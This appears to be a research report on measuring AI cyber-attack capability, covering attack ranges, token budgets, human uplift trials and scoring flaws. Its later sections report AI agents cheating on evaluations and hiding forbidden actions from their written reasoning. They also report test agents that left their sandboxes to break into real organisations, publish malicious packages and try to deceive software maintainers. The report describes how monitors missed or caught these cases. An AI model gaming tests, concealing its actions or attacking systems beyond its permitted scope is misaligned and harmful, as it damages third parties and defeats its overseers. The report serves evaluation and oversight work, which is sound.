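A completion rate of 3 in 10 corresponds to a success rate of 96.3 per cent at each step, and 6 in 10 corresponds to 98.4 per cent. Mythos Preview could therefore have doubled its completion rate by raising its success rate at each step by about two percentage points.

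AISI's results don't quite fit this simple model. With a 96.3 per cent chance of success at each step, an agent would complete 18 steps on average, but Mythos Preview averaged 22 in April. Its three complete runs account for 96 of about 220 steps, so the seven failed runs averaged nearly 18 steps each, where the model predicts 12. Opus 4.6 also got further than its completion rate would suggest. It averaged 16 steps, which should go with about two completed attacks in ten, but it completed none. With so few runs, these differences could be chance, but they are what we would expect if some of the later steps were much harder than the rest.

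Suppose an agent succeeds at 31 of the steps 99.9 per cent of the time and at the remaining one 31 per cent of the time. It would still complete about 30 per cent of its attacks, and most of its failures would come at that one step. The open model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which suggests that it had reached a hard step. AISI cautions that a model that stalls like this may lack the skill for that step or may be unable to keep a long plan going.

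Retries affect the completion rate even more. Suppose each try at a step succeeds 80 per cent of the time. The agent would complete less than 0.1 per cent of attacks with one try per step, 27 per cent with up to two, and 77 per cent with up to three. An agent that makes frequent mistakes can therefore finish a long attack if it recovers from them.

These figures assume that the agent notices each failure, that the failure does no lasting damage and that the next try is independent of the last. An agent that keeps acting on the same wrong idea gains little from a third try. It may also fail to notice that anything went wrong. In *Where Cyber Agents Struggle*, Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to grade the explanations that the checking model gave for its verdicts in Mamun and colleagues' network experiment. On a scale from 0 to 1, explanations of failure scored 0.92 for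 caution and explanations of success only 0.70. No person checked the grades, but they suggest that agents sometimes continue as if a failed step had succeeded.

Ten runs are also too few to measure an agent's completion rate precisely. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate is 7 to 65 per cent if an agent succeeds in 3 of 10 runs, and 26 to 88 per cent if it succeeds in 6. If both checkpoints of Mythos Preview had a true rate of 45 per cent, the newer one would beat the older by three or more runs about one time in eight. GPT-5.5's change from 2 to 3 successes is not evidence of improvement.

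The difference between Opus 4.6 and the newer Mythos Preview is much harder to attribute to chance. Mythos Preview had all six successes in the two models' twenty combined runs, which would happen less than 1 per cent of the time if the successes were distributed by chance alone. AISI would need roughly a hundred runs to measure a completion rate to within about ten percentage points. At Opus 4.6's cost of about $85 a run, that would be about $8,500 for one model on one range.

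### What more tokens buy

Every retry uses tokens, so a long attack needs a large token budget. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. With a limit of 10 million, every model would have scored zero.

How an attacker divides the tokens also matters. She could use 100 million on one long run or on ten runs of 10 million each. For a short exploitation task, ten fresh starts may work better, because the model may find the right idea in one of them. On The Last Ones, all ten short runs would have ended before the attack was complete.

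In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and Irregular studied how token budgets affect success on shorter tasks. The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, or 5.4 points for each. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million.

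The rule held far beyond the usual test limits, though it can't hold forever because no success rate exceeds 100 per cent. Agents solved about another 8 per cent of AISI's tasks when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run with the larger limit cost about $10 on average, which most attackers could afford. To use this many tokens, the agents had a tool that condensed their earlier work so that more of it fitted into the model's context window. AISI cannot say exactly how much of the gain came from this set-up and how much from the models.

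Tight token limits reduce performance most on the longest tasks, because the number of tokens an agent needs grows with the time a person would take. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the estimated time horizon at 80 per cent success from about 2 hours to 14. Newer models also benefit more from extra tokens. Over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60 per cent steeper at the larger budget, so a low limit understates both the models' abilities and their rate of improvement.

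Even so, a bigger budget isn't always worth the money. Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, including the cost of failed attempts. It is high with a very small budget because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra tokens go to runs that can no longer succeed. An intruder who can choose among thousands of small offices would stop near the budget where the cost per success is lowest. A government's hackers who want one particular network might reasonably spend far more, so a test that stops at that budget understates what they could do.

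### When good single-task scores don't add up

A test of a single skill gives the agent a defined problem. If the task is to exploit a program, the agent can assume that the program has a flaw to find. In a real operation, it has to decide which program to attack, when to give up and whether something it learned earlier changes the plan. For this reason, Irregular rates planning separately on its SOLVE+ scale and tests it with CyScenarioBench.

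Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a working draft, explains how the company builds its scenarios. The designers analyse a real incident and draw the attacker's options as an attack tree, a diagram of the possible routes to a goal and what each step requires. They then build a new simulated organisation where those options exist. Irregular keeps the scenarios private.

The draft distinguishes three levels of test. A task-level test covers one skill, a path-level test covers a sequence of steps along one branch of the tree, and a campaign-level test requires the agent to find its own way through a full attack with several possible routes. The environments can include monitoring tools that react to the agent and simulated employees whom it can try to deceive, and who are more or less wary depending on their jobs. These features cover parts of an attack that AISI's ranges omit, although deceiving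 a simulated employee is weak evidence that an agent could deceive a real one.

For a while the gap between tasks and operations was stark. In an undated post, Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*, the company reports that some recent models had mostly mastered its single tasks, including those it rated hard, while no model it had tested could solve any of its scenarios. The gap has since narrowed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI models on both kinds of test:

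| Average success rate | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Single tasks: network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Single tasks: vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Single tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did well at attacking networks and exploiting flaws but succeeded in only about a quarter of its attempts at whole scenarios. Astra more than doubled that rate and solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. Its evasion score was barely different from Sol's, so better evasion probably doesn't explain the improvement. Astra's near-perfect reliability on the other tasks may explain part of it, since small gains at each step multiply over a long chain, and better planning may explain the rest. These scores can't show how much each contributed. Anthropic has also adopted CyScenarioBench and reports Claude Opus 5's results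 on it.

Lohrasbi and colleagues looked for the cause of failure more directly. They had five AI judges read the complete logs of each model's best run on the two attacks in the earlier network experiment and name the main obstacle. On the nine-step attack with an expert's plan, the judges most often named poor execution for three of the four main models and were split between execution and planning for the fourth. When the models worked with full autonomy, planning was the most frequently named obstacle, or tied for it, in six of the seven logs that all five judges assessed across both attacks.

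This only partly fits the idea that planning is a separate skill. On the ten-step attack, the judges attributed both Claude models' failures mainly to planning, even though an expert had already divided the attack into steps. A model still has to plan how to carry out each step, and a bad plan for one step can stop the attack. The judges often disagreed, and no human expert checked their conclusions.

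Low scores on single tasks can also mislead. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 did not get its own code running for any of the 41 browser flaws, while the strongest models did so for 20 on average. Yet Kimi K3 took over all of The Last Ones once. An intruder can evidently take over a weakly defended network without being able to break a modern browser, so an exploitation score alone would have understated the danger to the accounting office.

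### What the ranges leave out

AISI's ranges also start from an assumed breach, so a completed run covers only the later part of the kill chain. If an intruder got into one office in ten, and her agent then took over six in ten of those networks, she would control 6 per cent of the offices she tried. That may be enough for her if trying another office takes little effort.

These ranges also have no active defenders or defensive tools, so an agent isn't penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. If each of the 32 steps carried a 2 per cent chance of alerting someone who then shut the attack down, a completion rate of 6 in 10 would fall to about 3 in 10, even if the agent never retried a step.

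The Last Ones also contains a route to full control because its designers put one there. A real network may have no such route, or one that depends on a flaw nobody has found. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks once it has access. The institute plans ranges with active monitoring, with software that checks each machine for signs of attack, and with defenders who respond in real time. These ranges will still be simulations, and only tests on live networks can show how well the results apply to them.

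Irregular found that the abilities it saw in Astra did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI counts a model as "Critical", its highest level of cyber risk, if the model can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. Completing The Last Ones does not meet that condition, because the range is not hardened. OpenAI also counts a model as Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened, critical systems without human help, even if it cannot carry out the rest of an attack.

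## How much do AI systems help human attackers?

The ranges show what an agent does working alone. A person using the same agent may get more out of it by correcting its mistakes, or less by giving poor instructions or giving up early. Tests of a model alone measure neither effect. For example, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI reported in December 2026 that two OpenAI models had compromised a hardened simulated company network, but AISI did not measure how much they would help a human attacker.

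### What a trial with people measures

For a single task, uplift is the share of people who succeed with AI minus the share of the same people who would succeed without it. Researchers can't observe both outcomes for the same person, because someone who has solved a challenge can't attempt it afresh. They therefore give AI to some participants, withhold it from a control group and compare the results. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these trials from benchmarks, which mostly compare AI systems with one another, and from red-teaming, in which people probe a system but often without the controls needed to show what caused the result.

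Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI differ from those who don't. Suppose 60 per cent of skilled people and 20 per cent of unskilled people can solve a challenge, with or without AI. If four in five AI users are skilled but only one in five non-users are, 52 per cent of users and 28 per cent of non-users will solve it. AI will then appear to raise the success rate by 24 percentage points despite having no effect. If researchers assign AI by coin toss, both groups will have roughly the same mix of skill, and any difference in their success rates will come from AI or from chance.

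Even randomised trials of AI are hard to interpret, as Paskov and colleagues learned from interviews with 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies. A developer may change the model halfway through. People in the control group may use AI anyway, since many everyday tools now include it. Participants also differ in how well they use AI, and they get better at it over time, so a result may not hold a year later.

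### RAND's trial of 2025 models

AISI commissioned RAND, an American research organisation, to run a randomised trial with people below expert level. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on 157 people who took part between September 2025 and January 2026. Some were novices, and others were technical people, including some with a background in security. Half had access to AI models, which they used as chatbots. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

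Participants had eight hours to work on three attack chains, each a series of questions. They covered network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Almost no one completed the two harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants. The estimated effects on completing a chain were generally not statistically significant, meaning chance alone could plausibly have produced them.

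The novices' gain was 18 percentage points, so if 20 per cent of novices finish the chain without AI, 38 per cent finish with it, nearly twice as many. RAND's summary gives neither a confidence interval for this gain nor the number of novices. If half the participants were novices, about 39 with AI and 39 without, and their completion rates were 38 and 20 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about −2 to 38 points. At those rates, RAND would have needed about 190 novices, more than the whole trial had, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gain of that size.

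The 13-point gap between novices and technical participants is even less certain because it compares two uncertain estimates, so Aguirre and colleagues call it limited evidence that novices benefit more. Almost everyone failed the harder chains, but AI may still have helped, because completion rates don't measure whether it brought people closer to success.

Scores on the separate questions are more informative here. AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain. The RAND team suggests that it gave them some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both, and did not speed up every later step equally. That could still matter to an accounting office, because an attacker who would once have given up after an hour may now keep trying. RAND advises security teams to prepare for more persistent attackers.

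Among people who completed a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as novices without it, and technical participants with AI were 1.4 times as fast as those without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. The comparison also loses part of the benefit of random assignment because it leaves out everyone who failed. If AI helped some weaker participants finish, but slowly, they would lower the AI group's average speed even though they had benefited from AI.

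Safeguards also reduced how much the models helped. Half the participants with AI were refused at least once, and 40 per cent of those needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial therefore measured the uplift from models with safeguards on, which most novices would be using.

### The same challenges with 2026 agents

By April 2026, before the trial's results were out, newer models had already overtaken the ones used in it. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes how RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person intervened only when processes stopped responding.

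RAND's re-test measured how well the agents performed, not how well people would perform with them. It was not a second uplift trial, because RAND did not randomly assign novices to use an agent or work without one. RAND also replaced older models with newer ones and chatbots with an agent that runs commands itself, so the re-test can't show how much each change contributed. In at least one case, a model also saved time and money by building on progress a different model had left on the target. An attacker might find such leftovers on a badly repaired system, but in a test they make the later model look faster and cheaper than it would be on a fresh system.

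The first trial still provides a rough comparison. Almost none of its participants completed the harder chains in eight hours, even with a chatbot. If novices using an agent succeeded half the time, their uplift on those chains would be close to 50 percentage points. The re-test did not measure how often novices would succeed with an agent. They would have to install it, state the goal, notice when a process had stopped and get past any refusals. These tasks need much less expertise than writing an exploit, and a chatbot can help with the installation.

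Sperisen and colleagues conclude that unskilled people can probably exploit many unpatched systems now or will be able to very soon. The evidence supports this more strongly for neglected servers than for monitored networks, because nobody was defending the targets in RAND's challenges. The team says future tests need active defenders. AI agents also change who can use published methods, since a novice's agent may be able to follow instructions that the novice could not.

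### Teams with and without AI at NeuroGrid

Competitions have larger samples than RAND's trial, but entrants choose whether to use AI. The largest comparison comes from NeuroGrid, a 72-hour event with 36 challenges held in November 2025. Its organiser, Hack The Box, sells security training and recommends more training based on the results. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* reports that 120 teams using AI agents under human supervision and 958 human-only teams attempted at least one challenge.

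The main result is that AI teams had 3.2 times the solve rate of human-only teams. Hack The Box got this figure by averaging the ratios for each challenge, which can give a lot of weight to challenges that few teams solved. Suppose 40 per cent of AI teams and 20 per cent of human-only teams solve an easy challenge, while 4 per cent and 1 per cent solve a hard one. The ratios are 2 and 4, which average 3, but the average AI team solves only 2.1 times as many challenges as the average human-only team.

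Much of the gap also comes from teams that solved nothing, which were 517 of the 958 human-only teams and 33 of the 120 AI teams. Some of them may have barely tried. (The organiser says 73.3 per cent of AI teams solved at least one challenge, but 87 of 120 is 72.5 per cent.) Among teams that solved at least one, AI teams solved 27 per cent of the challenges and human-only teams 16 per cent, a ratio of 1.7.

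The advantage shrank from 3.2 among all teams to 1.69 among the top 5 per cent. If Hack The Box ranked AI and human-only teams separately, the top 5 per cent included only six AI teams. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32, but there were eight times as many human-only teams, so one of them was more likely to be exceptional. Hack The Box reports that AI teams were 43 per cent faster overall, while Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes them as marginally slower on average. In both accounts, the best AI teams were several times faster than the best human-only teams.

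Skill and AI use were strongly linked in a later Hack The Box competition. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that only 54 teams in the 2026 event had registered an AI agent, but they included 17 of the top 25. Hack The Box does not claim that the agents caused those high rankings. Strong teams may have adopted AI earlier, a problem that random assignment avoids.

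### How experts and novices delegate

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) examines how people with different skills used the same AI assistant in a university competition. The study covered 41 of the competition's 95 participants, who had 24 hours to work on 17 new challenges. The researchers gave them an assistant with a choice of Claude models and analysed 2,299 messages from the chat logs.

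Participants most often pasted a whole challenge into the assistant and asked for a solution, although most had expected before the event to work with it by trial and error. People with more AI experience succeeded in 62 per cent of their tasks, compared with 27 per cent for people with less. The most skilled players told the assistant what they suspected and passed on relevant results and error messages. Weaker players often asked it to solve the same challenge again without adding anything, which worked only 13 per cent of the time. Novice AI users accounted for 91 per cent of the problems with refusals.

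Some beginners did well by using the assistant as a teacher. One participant with no experience in any of the subjects kept asking for explanations, used what they learned in later requests and solved several challenges. Of the participants with little security skill but a lot of AI experience, 64 per cent reached middling or high scores. That figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's table of participants, which seems to show only three people in this group.

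The study also can't separate skill with AI from skill in security. Tang and colleagues measured AI experience by the number of security challenges a person had already solved with AI, so their "AI experts" had practised what the competition tested. Participants rated themselves, and the researchers did not assign them at random.

The team ran four autonomous agents on the same challenges, with the same Claude models and up to three attempts per challenge. The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points in about four hours for roughly $95, enough for second place among the human teams. It used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the participants could also use through their assistant, so a better model can't explain its lead over most of the teams. The move from chatbot to agent therefore probably mattered in RAND's re-test too.

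*AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) reports a similar result from a 2025 student competition. Autonomous agents and human-agent hybrids solved more of the challenges that required repeated testing than people who directed the AI at each step did.

### Does AI level skill or multiply it?

AI could help novices catch up with experts, so that more people can carry out attacks. It could instead help experts at least as much as novices, putting them further ahead. RAND's trial is weak evidence for the first possibility, but the chat logs suggest that people need skill to get much out of a chatbot.

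The AI advantage in NeuroGrid was smallest among the best teams, which appears to support levelling. But an advantage can grow as a ratio while shrinking in percentage points. On very easy challenges, an average of 42.6 per cent of AI teams and 19.1 per cent of human-only teams succeeded. On easy challenges, one step harder, the figures were 20.1 and 5.9 per cent. The ratio rose from 2.2 to 3.4, while the gap fell from 23.5 to 14.2 points. Comparisons between weak and strong teams have the same problem. A team that already solves 60 per cent of challenges can't triple its score, however much AI helps it, so a shrinking ratio is poor evidence that experts gain less.

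Evidence from real misuse also suggests that AI somewhat narrows the skill gap between attackers. Anthropic examined accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity and concluded that attackers no longer need the highest level of technical skill to work across the whole kill chain. Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic studied 832 cases from the year to March 2026, and that the share involving medium- or high-risk actors rose from 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the last six. However, the study included only cases with enough detail to assess, and these show what people used the model for but not how many could have managed without it.

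The two readings probably apply to different targets. Where an agent can finish an attack alone, as in RAND's challenges, a novice can do nearly as well as an expert. Where it can't, someone still has to notice its mistakes and suggest a better approach. Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* found that agents from late 2025 became less effective and more expensive when they had less direction. At the accounting office, a novice may now be able to break into an old server with a known flaw, while an experienced intruder still has the advantage on a well-kept network. As agents improve, they can finish attacks on more targets alone.

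To test directly whether AI closes the gap between novices and experts, researchers would have to randomly assign people from both groups to work with or without the same agent, and also run the agent alone. If novices and experts with the agent both did about as well as the agent alone, AI would have closed the gap on that task. If only the experts with the agent did better than the agent alone, their skill would still make a difference.

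## What can make a test result misleading or a test unsafe?

A test score is too high if an agent gets the flag without using the skill the task was meant to test, and too low if the set-up keeps the agent from using a skill it has. If an exploitation score is too high, the accounting office may pay for faster patching before it needs to. A score that is too low is probably worse, because the office may keep patching once a month when an intruder can have a working exploit the same day.

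A test can also cause harm directly. In 2026, AI agents being tested attacked real organisations, in several cases after evaluators made mistakes that can also make a score misleading.

### Flags without the intended attack

An agent can obtain a flag without attacking anything. The solution may have been in the model's training data, which researchers call contamination. An agent with internet access may find a published solution during the test. The task may also be badly built, with the flag stored where the agent can read it.

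*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The team ran six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 240 challenges from four public benchmarks. The agents produced 1,056 correct flags in 1,388 usable attempts. For each one, the team used the log to find where the flag first appeared and whether the agent had carried out a real attack on the target by then.

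| How the agent got the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked the target | 770 | 72.9% |
| Worked it out in its reasoning, as people confirmed | 115 | 10.9% |
| Read it from the target without a demonstrated attack | 151 | 14.3% |
| Recalled it from training or looked it up | 17 | 1.6% |
| Guessed it, found it leaked in the run, or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

The last three rows make up 16.2 per cent of the flags, and for these the log does not support the success. Badly built tasks were a much bigger problem than contamination or lookups. Milner and colleagues also report stricter scores that count only the first row, which lowers every model's result by 17 to 23 per cent. Those scores are probably too strict, because reasoning out an answer can be a legitimate way to solve a puzzle, for instance in cryptography.

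The size of the error depended mainly on the benchmark. The unsupported share was 8.6 per cent on CTFTiny, a small set of competition tasks, and 31 per cent on Cybench. But the stricter scoring also changed the order of the models, so a ranking based on flags alone is unreliable. Removing a few bad tasks would not solve the problem, because only five challenges exposed the flag to all six models. On many others, one model carried out the attack and another got the flag without doing so.

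Milner and colleagues used two AI judges from different companies, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so that any bias towards a judge's own model family could be noticed. The main figures come from the Claude judge. People decided all 127 cases in which the flag first appeared in the agent's own reasoning. Security researchers rechecked 92 of the other flags without seeing the verdicts. They agreed with 93.5 per cent of the verdicts that an attack was genuine and 86.7 per cent of the verdicts that it was not. Those percentages fit 72 of 77 and 13 of 15, so the second figure rests on only about fifteen flags. If the researchers were right whenever they disagreed, and their sample was typical, about 19 per cent of flags would not be supported by a genuine attack.

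A simpler check, in which the team searched for suspicious commands at the point where the flag appeared, did not separate genuine solutions from unsupported ones. It flagged 28 per cent of the genuine solutions and 29 per cent of the unsupported ones. The same command can be legitimate analysis in one run and a shortcut in another, depending on what the agent had done before.

Contamination and looked-up answers can matter more in other set-ups. Milner and colleagues cite *CTFusion* (2026), in which agents solved 14.4 per cent of an older public set of challenges but 6.3 per cent of those from live competitions. Some of that gap may exist because the live challenges were harder. Adding web search raised one agent's score from 12.6 to 24.1 per cent, and several of its flags came from published solutions. Similar doubts led OpenAI to retest GPT-6 Astra on newer browser flaws, where its score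 fell sharply.

### How often agents break the rules

An agent that reads an exposed flag may not have broken any rule. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) counts as cheating any attempt to go outside a task's scope or break its rules. Common examples were searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target and probing the test software for the answer. The institute uses "cheating" without implying intent to deceive.

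All five models in the analysis tried to cheat. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, they did so in 7.8 per cent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview, the lowest rate, and 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, the highest (67 of 475 runs). GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest OpenAI model in the group, tried in 12.6 per cent. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability, and AISI thinks training methods matter a good deal.

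These rates come from an AI monitor that read the logs and may have missed cases, so they are minimums. They also include failed attempts, so they do not mean that 8 to 14 per cent of AISI's successes are false. AISI's staff read the transcripts behind its published capability results and know of no successful cheating in them, though they may have missed some.

Reading a model's log is a much more reliable way to detect cheating than asking the model. When asked, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not much better as evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40 per cent of cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87 per cent of its cheating actions.

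### Scores that come out too low

An attempt that would have succeeded can fail if its budget is too small, as AISI's range tests showed. Milner and colleagues stopped any attempt that reached $3 and counted it as failed. On Cybench, their median model found the flag in 36 per cent of runs. Yet Claude Opus 4.8, one of the six models they tested, solved 74 per cent of Cybench attempts in Kassianik and colleagues' tests, which had a lower limit of $2.10. The spending limit therefore can't explain the gap. Differences in agent software and broken test environments may each explain part of it.

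In one of the Cybench runs that Milner and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the target and instead took the flag from the written solution in the competition organisers' public files. The fault prevented the model from solving the task legitimately and also led to a false success. These two kinds of error don't necessarily cancel out, and a single success rate doesn't show either.

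Anthropic saw how much tools matter when it entered Claude in seven security competitions in 2025. In one contest for school students, Claude made its slowest progress while a researcher pasted the challenges into a chat window, and did much better with direct access to a standard set of security tools. In another, the researchers accidentally gave it an outdated version of a tool for running commands. Claude never managed to log in to one server because the server showed every visitor an animated aquarium. Pictures of fish filled Claude's working text, and the summary that replaced that text left out what Claude had been trying to do.

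An evaluator who saw only the score might have concluded that Claude could not manage a server, but a determined attacker would have turned off the animation. Testers can therefore show that a model has a skill much more easily than they can show that it lacks one.

Refusals also lower scores, as with Claude Fable 5's zero on Cybench. Evaluators usually ask the developer to turn off the safeguards that cause refusals so they can measure the model's underlying skill, but this makes a poorly isolated test more dangerous.

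### Checking a score

Private tasks protect against both contamination and lookups, as long as nobody leaks them. But outsiders can't inspect them for exposed flags or broken targets, so they have to trust the evaluator's own checks.

Fresh competitions offer another protection, because the organisers write new challenges and people attempt them at the same time. That protection weakens for later models once the solutions are public. Results also vary widely between competitions. Claude solved 19 of 20 challenges in a March 2025 contest between AI systems and people, but none in two elite contests the following month. Later models are far stronger, but the spread shows how much the choice of competition matters. Accidents can also affect rankings. Anthropic started Claude 32 minutes late in the March contest, and it finished 30th of 161 teams instead of an estimated 22nd.

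Evaluators can also include a task that has no legitimate solution. If an agent returns the correct flag, it must have used a shortcut or guessed. The task also shows what the agent does when it is stuck, which can be dangerous if the evaluators did not intend the task to be unsolvable. AISI once set an unsolvable task by mistake, and the model tried to get into AISI's evaluation systems by running code on an outside internet service. The attempt set off an alert and did no damage.

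When reviewers find suspect runs, they have to decide how to count them. Suppose an agent returns the flag in 60 of 100 runs, and reviewers think ten of those used a shortcut. Its success rate is 60 per cent if the ten count as successes, 50 per cent if they count as failures and 56 per cent if the reviewers drop them. Counting them as failures may be too harsh, because the agent might have solved some of those tasks properly. Wang and colleagues published both counts for ExploitGym, so readers can choose between them.

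Which count is better depends on the shortcut. An intruder at the accounting office could also use a flaw that the testers overlooked, but she could not look up a solution, because nobody has published one for the office's network.

### Tests that reached real organisations

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI had not fully sealed off the tests, and it ran them without the safeguards and monitoring it used elsewhere. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents obtained limited private data and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that they reached a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and a user's account at another service.

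Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report says so. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and that roughly 700 took part in the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

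The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of these before the incident, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. This is good evidence that apparently impossible tasks contributed to the incident, though agents also spend longer on such tasks and so have more time to misbehave. Most of the agents already had the correct flag through a shortcut, but they carried on because they had read that the benchmark also checks how an agent got the flag. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

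OpenAI had a warning in late May, when one of its teams saw an agent with forbidden internet access. It had another on 27 June, when a security tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue.

The disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained access to three organisations' systems because Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had mistakenly left an internet connection open. In one case Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In another it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic later found a fourth case with the same kind of misconfiguration. In that case, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a real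 target.

In late July, agents in an AISI test tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and deceive its maintainers. AISI had deliberately given them internet access, but had no monitoring designed to watch the test live. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 runs and has found no resulting harm. In some of the runs, a mistake in the instructions had also made the task look impossible within its scope. Claude Mythos 5 was used in 43 of the 122 runs, including nine of the ten with out-of-scope actions. A rate of nine in 43 overstates how often a fresh agent would do this, because some later agents had found and used accounts and files that an earlier one left behind.

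The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* mentions that a Meta model also hacked a real company during a safety test. By the end of August, METR (2026) had found no evidence of such attacks in an initial scan of its own evaluations.

### Faulty test or faulty model?

Anthropic's first account mostly blamed the set-up. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, and Claude's written reasoning repeatedly described real systems as part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic withdrew part of that explanation, saying it should not have relied on Claude's own statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

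The new evidence came mainly from rerunning the models from points in the original logs with altered information. When researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was more responsive, and attacked much less often when the log contained signs that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model that had stopped by itself during the original incident continued in most of the reruns.

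Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness as well as to the open connection. It still thinks a sealed environment would have prevented all four incidents, but the reruns show that a clearer warning about the internet might not have stopped Mythos 5.

The company has since added a test task that cannot be solved within its permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of these simulations, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so their result is weak evidence of what they would do to a real company.

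### Changes to the tests

Anthropic paused its cyber evaluations and has since restarted them under new rules. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to do the following:

- Run tests in a hardened sandbox, normally without internet access, and verify this before each evaluation.
- Confirm that each task has a solution.
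- State which targets and actions are allowed, and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment.
- Monitor the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and end any run that leaves its scope.

AISI is also adding network controls, live monitoring and checks that tasks are solvable. It now requires staff to justify internet access for each test. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI requires automated monitoring of the model's reasoning in every evaluation that involves tools. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm, they should pause the activity.

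OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved that monitoring using lessons from this incident, so the claim is weaker evidence of how it would perform in an unfamiliar one. When Anthropic tried its new after-the-fact reasoning monitors on its own incidents, they missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably.

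Searches of old logs can miss cases too. Anthropic's first search missed the January incident, which stayed undetected for about seven months. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar severity. Before the January case became public, the office of US Representative Casar had already criticised the company for taking three months to notice an April incident.

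The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate its four cases. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received access in October comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, and METR may publish its findings without prior approval, apart from limited redactions. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that a METR report of 5 November, which covers how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, is separate from the investigation of the incidents.

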